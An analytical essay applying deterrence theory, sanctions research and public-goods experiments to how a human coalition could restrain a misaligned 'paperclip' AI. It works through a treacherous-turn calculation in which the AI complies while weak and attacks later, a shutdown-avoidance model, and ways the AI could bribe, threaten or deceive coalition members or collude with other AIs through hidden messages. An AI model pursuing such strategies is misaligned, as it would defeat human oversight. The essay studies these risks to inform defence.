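In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), the political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour call a threat credible only if the side making it would prefer to carry it out when the time came. A particular defender may or may not have this preference, and the challenger may be unsure which is true. Zagare and Kilgour dropped the assumption, common in Cold War theory, that nuclear war was the worst possible outcome for both sides. Under that assumption, a rational defender would always give in after an attack, so it was hard to explain why its threats had deterred anyone.

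The paperclip AI might not know whether sanctions would cost the coalition $20 billion or $80 billion. If detection and punishment always work, the AI should comply when it is more than 80% sure that the cost is $20 billion. If there is only a 90% chance that both work, it needs to be about 89% sure. A coalition should therefore want the AI to know its costs if its sanctions are cheap, and want to keep them secret if they are expensive.

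An AI that predicts the coalition well is therefore a problem mainly if the coalition is bluffing. Human deterrence has often failed because an aggressor misjudged the defender's resolve. A coalition that truly preferred to punish would run less risk of this if the AI could work out its preferences and also judged its capabilities correctly.

In Zagare and Kilgour's theory, increasing the harm a conflict does to the challenger stops helping beyond a certain point, and a punishment that would harm the defender too much is not credible. A milder threat can therefore deter better. For example, a sanction might cost the coalition $20 billion and leave the AI with 50 million paperclips after a failed seizure. If the coalition is certain to impose it, and detection and punishment together work 90% of the time, the AI has a 10% chance of success. It needs a chance of about 11% to break even, so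 it complies, if only just. A sanction that would leave the AI with nothing but cost the coalition $80 billion does not deter the AI, because the coalition would not impose it.

Zagare and Kilgour also stress how much the challenger values the status quo, which corresponds to C in the break-even formula. Their approach suits a perceptive AI better than the tactics for making threats believable when carrying them out would harm the coalition, because the coalition doesn't have to hide what it would really do. But the coalition needs at least one effective punishment that it could bear to carry out. By Vermeer's account, it may have none once an AI has spread around the world.

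### What denial can do instead

Strong locks on the steelworks obstruct any intruder, and because the coalition has already paid for them, they work whether or not it would later decide to retaliate. They also work when the coalition doesn't know what the intruder wants. To punish an AI, the coalition has to know whether it would suffer more from losing wire, computing power or toothbrush bristles. A lock that stops 90% of attempts does so whichever of these the AI values, and even if the AI can't be deterred because it values only total victory.

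Whether the locks also deter the AI depends on its goal. If they reduce the chance of success to 10%, an AI with a break-even chance of 20% will stay away, but one with a break-even chance of 5% will try. If it loses nothing by failing, it can keep trying, and an AI with a 10% chance each time is more likely than not to succeed within seven attempts. Even a modest punishment for failure would help, especially one that took away the tools the AI needed to try again.

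Denial can cost more than punishment, because the coalition pays for it even if no attempt comes. Guarding the steelworks for $3 billion a year would cost $60 billion over twenty years, more than the steelworks is worth. The coalition would also have to guard its mines, ports and power stations, or the AI would attack whichever was weakest. A credible threat to wreck the mills could protect all of these, and the coalition would pay for the punishment only if the threat failed.

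### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most prominent proposal for deterrence in AI policy relies mainly on denial. It comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would tolerate a rival's attempt to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Other states would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would think an attempt worthwhile. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

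"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of possible escalating responses to a rival's AI project. A state would begin by spying on the rival's AI developers, then secretly interfere with the training of their models. It could then move to overt cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that serve them, followed by physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. The paper argues that defending a project against all this would be impractical. Building a data centre deep underground, for example, could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

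This scheme is meant to deter states, not AI agents. Hendrycks and his co-authors address the danger of uncontrolled AI agents through "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful chips and models out of the wrong hands. They do want the threat of sabotage to discourage a state from letting AI systems design their own successors without human involvement, which they call an "intelligence recursion", because the state might lose control of the result. But that threat is still aimed at the government responsible, before any uncontrollable AI exists.

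*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, compares the scheme with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the "red line" that a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. Two more require the deterring state to have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The last two are that the threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain by crossing the line, and that the rival responds to such incentives.

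MIRI finds the red line especially weak. AI models improve gradually and across many skills at once, so a state could approach an intelligence recursion in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Foreign governments would struggle to follow this progress without inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, since a state can't make the threat effectively without the information the inspections would provide.

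MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that in war games about AI, sabotage by the United States and China slowed both countries but stopped neither, though it admits that the sample is small. A delay might not make a state give up if it hoped to dominate the world or feared that a rival would. Stopping such a state could require threats against targets unrelated to AI, which would change the strategy from denial to punishment and make it much more dangerous.

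*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes another objection from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, who argue that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project the rival sabotages. In the break-even formula, C would then roughly equal L, and the state may as well continue its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, although it relies on pre-emption. Sabotage would stop an AI project before the state running it could benefit, and that state can expect this without knowing who would carry out the sabotage. They also argue that red lines can be useful without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have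 to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months or years, long enough for others to intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state determined to continue anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Continuing would also reveal its intentions and give others grounds to escalate. They don't believe a state expecting such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. This is plausible for a state with a great deal to lose outside its AI programme, but it means MIRI is partly right, because the deterrent then rests on threats beyond sabotage of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja see the arrangement as a way to gain some years in which states could agree on a system of inspection. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips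 or their concentration in large data centres, where violations are easier to see and to prevent.

Some of this applies to a coalition facing the paperclip AI. The coalition should act before the AI's attempt is complete, prepare a range of responses and make clear the order in which it would use them. The threat can work even if the AI doesn't know which member would cut its power, as long as it knows that one of them probably would. Controlling chip supplies would help against a state or an AI, if the coalition established that control early enough.

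Other parts of deterrence between states don't apply to an AI. A government that gives up a bid for superintelligence still has its cities, economy and ordinary AI services, all of which a rival can threaten. The paperclip AI has only its prospects of making paperclips to lose. A state's largest data centres are also hard to hide from satellites, whereas an AI might spread its copies among millions of ordinary computers.

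Pre-emption also conflicts with assuring the AI that it won't be attacked if it complies, since states under MAIM may sabotage a project because they fear what it could soon do. The coalition would have to respond only to acts the AI could avoid, such as breaking into the works or disabling the chip controls, and leave a compliant AI alone even as it became more capable.

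## Keeping the coalition together

A coalition that would gain by punishing the AI may still fail to do so, because its members decide separately. Suppose ten members own equal shares of the $50 billion steelworks, so each loses $5 billion if the AI keeps it. Sanctions to recover it cost $20 billion, or $2 billion each if everyone pays. Every member would rather pay $2 billion than lose $5 billion. But if each member's payment adds ten percentage points to the chance that the sanctions work, paying $2 billion reduces that member's expected loss by only $0.5 billion. The rest of the benefit goes to the other nine.

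| Expected loss to one member | The other nine pay | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | $2 billion | $6.5 billion |
| It does not pay | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |

Each member saves $1.5 billion by not paying, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, the AI keeps the steelworks and each member loses $5 billion. This is second-order free riding, or leaving others to bear the cost of punishing wrongdoers while enjoying the benefit. The AI can work this out too, so it will expect r, the chance that the coalition acts, to be close to zero.

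A member with a large enough stake would act even if no one else did. If one member owned half of the steelworks, it would lose $25 billion by doing nothing, so it would do better to pay the whole $20 billion itself. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) similarly finds that punishers in repeated games can benefit overall if the cooperation they restore is valuable enough to them. A coalition is therefore safer if one member has a lot to lose. An AI that understood this would rather take a little from each of many owners than a lot from one.

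### What people do when punishing costs them money

People punish more than this arithmetic predicts. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play a game in groups of four. Each round, every student received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a joint project. A token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four students, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. Each student finished the round with 32 tokens if all four contributed everything, but a student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything finished with 44.

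In half of the rounds, the students then saw what each person had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each "punishment point" took away a tenth of the target's earnings. One point cost the punisher one token, three points cost four, and ten cost thirty. Three points left a lone free rider with 30.8 tokens, slightly less than he would have earned by contributing. The three contributors could impose this for one token each, but one acting alone would have paid four.

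A purely selfish student had no reason to spend anything on this. The students knew when the game would end, and they could not track any individual from one round to the next. Some groups stayed together throughout, while in other sessions the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round.

| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
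|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped in the first round in which punishment was possible, before anyone had used it, so the students evidently expected each other to punish low contributors, and they were right. In groups that stayed together, a student who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings.

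Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, and suggest that emotions make a threat credible even when a calculating person would not carry it out. A coalition of people might therefore have a higher r than the steelworks table implies, but a coalition of AI systems might not, unless their developers had given them something equivalent to anger.

How much people punish also depends on how much the target loses for each token they spend. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, ran almost the same game with 120 people, but varied this loss from one token to four. To cancel the 12 tokens that a lone free rider gained, the other three players had to spend 12 tokens between them when the loss was one token, but only three when it was four.

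When each unit a player spent on punishment took one unit from the target, contributions fell over time. They stayed roughly level when it took two units, and rose when it took three or four. In the last two rounds, 79% of players in the game without punishment contributed nothing, while 75% of those with the strongest punishment contributed everything. Groups with the weakest punishment ended up poorer than groups with none, because they spent so much on punishing each other. For a coalition, this favours sanctions that harm the AI much more than they burden members, such as disabling its chips.

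However, the comparison with a coalition is loose. The students punished members of their own group, who could start contributing again and make everyone richer, including the punisher. The paperclip AI is an outsider. The students also had ten rounds to learn what would happen to free riders, while a coalition may have only one round. Critics of this research add that communities outside the laboratory seldom rely on individuals to punish others at a personal sacrifice, and that lasting institutions tend to develop ways to punish that require little sacrifice.

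### Punishing only if enough others will

One way to keep a coalition together without much sacrifice is to find out first who else would join in. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argue that people in small societies gossip about an offender first and gang up on him only when they think it will work. They modelled this with groups of 18. Members can signal that they are willing to punish by giving up some of their own payoff. Everyone then decides whether to contribute to a joint task. Those who signalled punish shirkers only if at least a set number of others signalled too.

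The model also assumes that punishment becomes less costly as more punishers take part. In the main calculations, the cost to each punisher falls with the square of the number taking part. With four punishers, each bears a sixteenth of the cost of punishing alone, so their total cost is a quarter of a lone punisher's.

A willing member who finds too few others loses only the effort of signalling. She gains by being willing when the group has exactly the number it needs, because punishment would stop without her. If the group has more than enough, she would have done better to stay out. Boyd and his co-authors show that groups with exactly the right number can be common enough to keep some punishers in the population. Second-order free riders survive alongside the punishers without replacing them. When the rule required at least four punishers out of 18, groups achieved about two-thirds of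 the gains that higher thresholds could bring.

In this model, members must give up something substantial to signal. Otherwise, they could signal, enjoy the good behaviour this produced and then leave the punishing to others. A coalition's members would likewise need to do more than sign a declaration, perhaps by paying in advance for the equipment needed for sanctions.

The model describes evolution over many generations, which a coalition doesn't have. In the model, punishers that start out rare spread only if group members are somewhat related and cooperation is very valuable. But a threshold has the same effect in a coalition. Suppose the sanctions against the AI work if at least eight of the ten members pay, and fail otherwise. A member that expects exactly seven others to pay can spend $2.5 billion to save $5 billion, so free riding is no longer always its best choice.

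If punishment required all ten members to take part, each member's choice would be decisive, but a single absence would make the punishment fail. If each member independently has a 90% chance of taking part, all ten do so only 35% of the time, while at least eight do so 93% of the time. In the steelworks example, the product of d, r and v has to reach 0.8, so a coalition that needed all ten could not deter the AI even with perfect detection and weapons. The coalition therefore needs more members than the punishment requires, which gives members a reason to free ride.

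Members can reduce that temptation by paying into a common fund for sanctions before any offence occurs. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* cites work by Traulsen and colleagues in which most subjects chose this arrangement if it also punished second-order free riders. The other members could, for instance, refuse to trade with any member that didn't pay.

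The coalition can also give punishers something that free riders don't get. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) models punishers who recover from offenders what the offenders took from them. Similarly, the coalition might give members who paid for the sanctions the first claim on the recovered steelworks.

Punishers can also benefit directly from announcing their punishments. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) simulates agents playing a game in which each does best by cheating the other, and some agents give up part of their payoff to punish cheats. A punisher can give up a little more to announce what it has done, and some cheats then cooperate with it out of fear. The announcements increased cooperation even when punishers had to give up a lot to make them and punishing was not very efficient.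 But they protect only members known to punish, so an AI that heeded them might rob someone else instead.

### Agreeing on what counts as an offence

Members that are willing to punish the AI may still disagree about whether it has done anything wrong. Suppose it buys a third of the steelworks' shares through intermediaries. Some members see this as the start of a seizure and others as an investment. A member that considers it a seizure has to guess how many others agree, and if it guesses too high, it pays for sanctions that fail.

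The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast analysed this problem in *What Is Law?* (2012). In their model, buyers can discipline a dishonest seller only by boycotting him together, but each buyer has a private idea of what counts as dishonest. Their solution is a shared public standard and a recognised institution that classifies acts as wrongful or not. The institution's ruling helps even without police, because each buyer knows that the others have heard it too and so can predict what they will do. The buyers must also find the standard close enough to their own views to be worth enforcing.

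The coalition would need to publish a list of forbidden acts in advance and choose who will rule on doubtful cases. The list might forbid the AI to control more than a tenth of any steelworks, directly or through others. The AI could go right up to an exact limit, but if the limit were vague, it could go further while the members argued. The AI would also have a strong reason to corrupt whoever made the rulings.

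### How states have behaved

States have often faced a rival strong enough to dominate them all. Many theorists of international relations expected the threatened states to combine against it, which they call balancing, but each state also has a reason to leave the fighting to the others. William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested this expectation in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), with eight case studies from outside modern Europe covering more than 2,000 years.

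They found no general tendency towards a balance of power. Threatened states often failed to combine, because each hoped that others would bear the burden or because they were unsure who the real danger was. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its rivals one after another, helped by bribery and separate agreements. When no single state came to dominate, it was often because a conqueror could not administer what it had taken, or because new states had entered the system from outside. An AI that could copy its own administrators might not have trouble governing what it took.

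Europe provides a more encouraging example, though success took a long time. European powers formed six coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France before they forced Napoleon to abdicate in 1814. They had time to try again after losing, but a coalition facing a capable AI might not.

Economic sanctions more closely resemble the punishments a coalition might use. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott studied 115 cases from the twentieth century in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990) and counted 40 successes, or about 35%. Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five, which lowered the success rate to below 5%. He attributed 18 of the others to military force, found that the target had not given way in eight, said six were not really economic sanctions, and considered three impossible to decide.

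Elliott replied that governments seldom rely on sanctions alone, and that sanctions can deserve part of the credit when force is also used. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. Pape's count is the better guide for a coalition that would only cut off trade, and Elliott's for one that could also wreck the mills. Both counts may understate the effect of threatening sanctions, because a government that obeys to avoid them may never appear in the data.

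Sanctions do not always work better with more participants. Early statistical work found that sanctions with wide international support succeeded less often, perhaps because governments seek wide support in the hardest cases. Daniel Drezner argued in 2000 that they failed because members of improvised coalitions resumed trading with the target unless an international organisation held them to their promises. But in 2009 Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used newer data and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. If Drezner is right, the coalition should set up a body to monitor its own members before it needs to punish anyone.

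### How the AI could break the coalition up

An AI facing a coalition could try to break it up with many of the methods that competition authorities use against cartels. Cartel members, like coalition members, gain by holding together but are tempted to cheat. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects these methods for use against AI agents that collude.

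The simplest way for the AI to break the coalition is to buy members off. If all ten have promised to pay for sanctions that need at least eight contributors, the AI has to persuade three to withdraw. If those three know that their withdrawal will end the sanctions, each saves $2 billion but loses its $5 billion share of the steelworks, so it will want more than $3 billion. The AI could buy all three for a little over $9 billion and keep a steelworks worth $50 billion. Secret offers would be cheaper, because a member that thinks it is the only one withdrawing expects the sanctions to succeed without it and might accept almost nothing.

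Cartels have the same weakness. Idowu and colleagues explain that authorities often recommend sealed bids for contracts because a cartel member can then undercut the others without being caught immediately. In an open auction, the others would notice and retaliate. The coalition should therefore want its members' dealings with the AI to be as open as possible.

The AI could also offer members separate deals that get worse the longer they wait. Competition authorities promise immunity from fines to the first cartel member that confesses, and smaller reductions to those that follow. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The AI might promise cheap wire to the first member that left the coalition, half as much to the second and nothing to the rest. Members that would have preferred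 to stay together might then hurry to leave for fear of being last. But they would have to trust the AI to keep its promise once it had the steelworks, so a prudent member would demand the wire before leaving.

Rewarding informers can also help the coalition. The coalition could let the first member who reports a bribe offer from the AI keep the bribe and collect a bonus. The AI would then risk exposing its plan each time it approached a member.

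Threats may be cheaper for the AI than bribes, especially against a small member. If the AI could do $6 billion of damage to any member that joined the sanctions, joining would cost that member $8 billion in total to protect a $5 billion share. The other nine could promise to compensate it, at about $0.7 billion each, and would still be better off than if they lost the steelworks. But they would have to make the promise before the threat worked, and the AI might threaten several members at once.

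The results of the experiments with students may be too optimistic, because nobody could take revenge. Players learned how much punishment they had received but not who had given it. Nikiforakis also ran a version in which players could punish their punishers. Cooperation fell significantly, and groups earned less than in the game with no punishment. The coalition could hide which members had taken part in the punishment, as the experimenters did, but members could then shirk without anyone noticing.

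The AI could also spread doubt about what had happened, without having to convince anyone that it was innocent. Suppose each of ten members takes part only if the evidence persuades it, and good evidence has a 90% chance of persuading each one independently. At least eight then take part 93% of the time. If forged records and plausible excuses reduce each member's chance to 75%, at least eight take part only 53% of the time. A jointly trusted investigator would limit the damage, because a single finding with a 75% chance of going against the AI would replace ten separate judgements that must mostly agree.

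Doubt can also make punishment harmful. In experiments where players had unreliable information about who had contributed, the ordinary option to punish lowered average earnings, even in the long run. When players could punish very severely, they earned on average only about as much as in the game without punishment.

### AI systems as members

A coalition might be harder to divide if some of its members were AI systems, like the "posse" in Reay's example. de Almeida Prado, Dau and colleagues argue in *Can the pin factory defeat the paperclip factory?* that only a diffuse network of AIs with comparable power could keep society safe in the long term. They propose "watchmen" AIs to maintain an outcome that suits people even if many other AIs have goals that conflict with it. In their model, friction between AI systems is one of the main influences on whether power stays evenly spread.

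Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, raised a similar possibility on Twitter. He asked for the strongest arguments against a future in which many people have powerful AI and the balance of power among them keeps the law in force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered that there might well be a balance of power, but that humans would not be part of it. He argued that superintelligences could make "logical handshakes" with one another or jointly build systems they all trusted, and would naturally form a coalition without humans.

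In a logical handshake, each AI examines how the other makes decisions and verifies that the other will keep its side of a bargain if it does the same. This could end second-order free riding, because each of the ten members could commit to paying for sanctions if and only if it had verified that the other nine would pay. Refusing to pay would then stop the sanctions and cost a member $5 billion, whereas before it saved the member $1.5 billion.

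If the AIs can make verifiable promises to each other, they could also agree to take people's property. Suppose people own half of the world's steel, and nine AIs in the coalition are protecting it from the paperclip AI. If the nine let the paperclip AI join them and the ten divided the people's steel equally, each would gain 5% of the world's supply. People couldn't make a verifiable counteroffer, because nobody can inspect a human mind the way they can inspect an AI's.

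D'Angelo replied that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a language and deal with each other repeatedly, but the legal system still mostly works for their clients. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers could not casually wipe out everyone else. D'Angelo thought that AIs would not want to wipe people out, and that doing so would be worse for them than keeping people alive. Yudkowsky said that building even one AI that reliably didn't want to wipe people out is the unsolved problem of alignment. In his view, without such an AI, a coalition of AIs would have no reason of its own to protect people.

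Yudkowsky's argument is strong if AIs can verify each other and no longer need people. Nobody has shown that current systems can verify each other, and their developers cannot prove what the systems will do. People also still run the power stations and chip factories. An AI coalition that needed these would have a reason to keep people as members, at least until it could replace them.

However, AIs may not need proofs to work together against people's wishes. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also cite work by Motwani and colleagues showing that language models can hide messages to each other in ordinary text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated through a message board where they could not be sure who was writing.

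By contrast, in simulations by Chica and colleagues, collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty for high prices increased. But the designers could see every price and build the penalty into the programs' learning. Penalties are harder to apply to agents that can change identity. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that replaces a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs by 1%. An AI coalition member that had shirked its duties could escape its bad reputation in the same way.

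Idowu and colleagues suggest offering immunity to the first colluding agent that reports the others, and adding AI agents whose job is to find and report collusion. People in a mixed coalition could use both methods. The methods would work best among AIs that did not trust each other, and would fail against AIs that could verify that none of them had reported the others.

### Sanctions among language models

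Researchers have begun to test how groups of language models deal with uncooperative members. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) illustrate their fear with a fishing example. A hundred boats hear a warning about whales, 90 turn back, and the ten that ignore it return with a full catch. If nobody punishes those ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents will soon face such choices without the norms, reputations and laws that restrain people.

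Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this in *The Subtle Art of Defection*. Four language-model agents shared a resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. They talked in each round before deciding how much to take, and the resource collapsed if they took too much. In some runs, the researchers gave one agent a plan for exploiting the others, for instance through greed, lies or threats.

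| Model | Rounds before collapse, all four cooperative | Rounds before collapse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 (no collapse) | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 (no collapse) | 5.2 |
| Llama 405B | 10 | 3.5 |
| Llama 70B | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 |

One bad agent was enough to ruin the resource in most runs. The weaker models often ruined it without any help, so the bad agent's effect is clear only for the two GPT models. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested an agent that harmed others when they took too much. They class this strategy as uncooperative, but it was the least destructive of the six they tested. The other three agents could argue with an offender, but the experiment did not test whether fining or expelling the offender could have saved the resource.

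*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, tests sanctions more directly. Its agents play a public-goods game in which they choose between a group without sanctions and one whose members can give up some of their own payoff to reward or punish others. Some conventional language models sustained high cooperation, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did much worse. A possible explanation is that working through the payoffs leads a model to free ride because it earns more that way. If so, more capable members could make a coalition less reliable, unless they could also commit themselves to contributing.

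Models from the same period can differ greatly in how well they use punishment. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used costly punishment to earn more, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to. A coalition would therefore have to test the specific systems it meant to rely on, and retest them after each update.

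Such games can expose a bad design with little effort. If four agents can't protect a simulated fishery from one greedy member, the same arrangement shouldn't be trusted with a steelworks. Success in a game is much weaker evidence that a design would work elsewhere. The models in these experiments are already old, the tokens and fish have no value to them, and their play may reflect descriptions of famous games in their training data. None of them faced an opponent that could bribe them, threaten them or forge the evidence.

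## Hiding, striking first and outlasting the coalition

The coalition may have to stay together and restrain the AI for decades, which gives the AI more choices than a single all-or-nothing seizure. It can steal a little every year, wait until it is stronger, or endure punishment in the hope that the coalition will give up first.

### Punishment that lasts

Suppose the AI chooses each year between buying wire and stealing it. It makes 10 million paperclips in a year when it buys wire and 30 million in a year when it steals. If it steals, the coalition permanently cuts off most of its supplies from the next year, and it can then make only 2 million a year.

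The AI's choice depends on its discount factor, which is how much it values a paperclip made next year compared with one made this year. With a factor of 0.9, each further year of delay reduces a paperclip's value by a tenth.

| | First year | Each later year | Total value, factor 0.9 | Total value, factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy wire every year | 10 million | 10 million | 100 million | 20 million |
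| Steal, then lose supplies for good | 30 million | 2 million | 48 million | 32 million |

The more patient AI complies and the less patient one steals. If H is the AI's output in an honest year, T its output in a year of theft and P its output under punishment, the threat works when

δ × (T − P) ≥ T − H,

where δ is the discount factor. In this example, δ has to be at least 20/28, or about 0.71.

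Thompson derives the same condition for an AI too strong for any government to sanction. In his model, people respond to theft by moving production to a rival AI's territory or, if they can't leave, by producing less. Nobody has to fight the AI, and the threat to move is credible because people lose less by leaving than by staying to be robbed again. But he predicts only modest restraint. The AI never trades honestly if it can take things freely, and it takes as much as it can without driving people away or discouraging them from working.

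Delay weakens the threat of punishment. If the coalition takes k years to begin punishing and the AI steals throughout, δ<sup>k</sup> replaces δ in the condition. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, honest trading is worth 100 million paperclips. Theft is worth 96 million if the punishment starts after three years and 116 million if it starts after four. A coalition that needs four years to act therefore can't deter this AI, even though the punishment is certain and permanent.

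### Waiting out the punishers

A permanent punishment deters a patient AI more than an impatient one, because a patient AI gives more weight to later years. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient, since it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. An AI that counts all paperclips equally, whenever it makes them, has no reason to discount the future out of impatience. It should still discount for the chance that it won't be running next year.

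Patience instead makes the AI harder to deter if the punishment ends and the AI keeps what it took. Suppose sanctions hold the AI to 2 million paperclips a year after it seizes the steelworks, but it can make 30 million a year once the coalition lifts them. The sanctions would have to last 12 years to deter an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, and 125 years to deter a more patient one with a factor of 0.99. Few coalitions could credibly threaten sanctions that long, so against a patient AI they need a way to recover the steelworks or make it useless.

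Baliga and Sjöström point out a similar reversal in war. In many repeated games, patience helps two sides cooperate because each expects to meet the other again. But if war eliminates the loser, a patient side may accept the losses of fighting once to remove its opponent permanently. A patient AI may therefore be easy to deter from stealing wire but hard to deter from trying to end the coalition's power.

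### Complying while weak

An AI that would seize power if it could has a good reason to behave well while it is weak. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when such an AI complies until it is strong enough to succeed and then makes its attempt. Its chance of success, s, rises while its goal stays the same.

In the steelworks example, compliance is worth 100 million paperclips, success 500 million and failure nothing, so the AI breaks even at a 20% chance of success. Suppose its chance is 5% today and rises by three percentage points a year as it builds more mills and learns about the coalition's defences. That chance reaches 20% after five years. But the AI can also wait for better odds before trying. The table compares the two, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 million paperclips for each year of compliance.

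| Years from now | Chance of success | Value of an attempt now | Value of waiting a year, then attempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25 million | 46 million |
| 5 | 20% | 100 million | 113.5 million |
| 10 | 35% | 175 million | 181 million |
| 14 | 47% | 235 million | 235 million |
| 16 | 53% | 265 million | 262 million |

The AI should wait until year 14, when another year's delay no longer helps it. From year 5 it plans to stop complying eventually, but it does nothing the coalition could punish until year 14. The threat of punishment still matters during those years, because an AI that lost nothing by failing could try every year from the start. Deterrence has given the coalition fourteen years, but it hasn't made the AI want the steelworks any less.

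The coalition would learn little from those years of good behaviour, since an AI with friendly goals would behave the same way. The coalition could make the AI more cautious by staging false opportunities. If the AI sees an opening that would have a 40% chance of success if real, but thinks there is a 50% chance it is a trap, its overall chance of success is 20%. The coalition could also keep improving its defences so that s never reaches the break-even point.

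Opponents might become more determined to stop the AI as it grows. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the more harm a paperclip maximiser's production does to other agents, the more they gain from stopping it. The argument assumes that the agents are roughly equal in power. This incentive also offers less protection against an AI that avoids doing visible harm until it is ready.

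### When compliance carries its own risk

The steelworks figures apply to a coalition that leaves a compliant AI alone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines the case where people might shut down the AI even if it complies. In the paper's model, the AI earns one unit of reward for each time step it keeps running. In the main example, a compliant AI has a 1% chance of being permanently shut down at each step. The AI can instead confront people, which causes a one-time loss of reward but removes all risk of shutdown afterwards.

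The AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and a 99% chance of surviving each step, so compliance is worth

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25 steps of reward.

If the AI confronts people immediately, it gives up the first step's reward but collects all the later ones. Those are worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99, minus any further loss from the confrontation. Confrontation is better for the AI if that further loss is less than about 48.75 steps of reward. The AI will accept such a large loss because a 1% risk of shutdown per step adds up to a 63% chance within 100 steps.

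Less patient agents have less reason to fight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown per step, an agent gains from confrontation only if it loses less than about 3.7 steps of reward by fighting. If the risk is 1% and fighting loses it no reward, the agent gains only if its discount factor exceeds about 0.91.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so his AI has no reason to wait for better odds and either confronts people at once or never does. If confrontation could fail, and if failure yielded nothing and confrontation had no other downside, the AI would need at least a 50.25/99 chance of success, or about 51%, for confrontation to be worthwhile.

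That break-even chance depends heavily on how safe the AI expects to be if it complies. The next table keeps the discount factor at 0.99 and again assumes that failure yields nothing and confrontation has no other downside.

| Risk of shutdown per step while complying | Value of compliance | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | None: even certain success does not pay |
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
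| 1% | 50.25 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |

If the AI faced no risk of shutdown, fighting would leave it slightly worse off even if it were certain to win and lost only the first step's reward. If the risk were 10%, it should fight even if its chance of winning were only 10%.

Assurance is so effective in this model partly because the AI gains only safety by winning. The paperclip AI would also gain a steelworks, so it might attack even if complying were perfectly safe.

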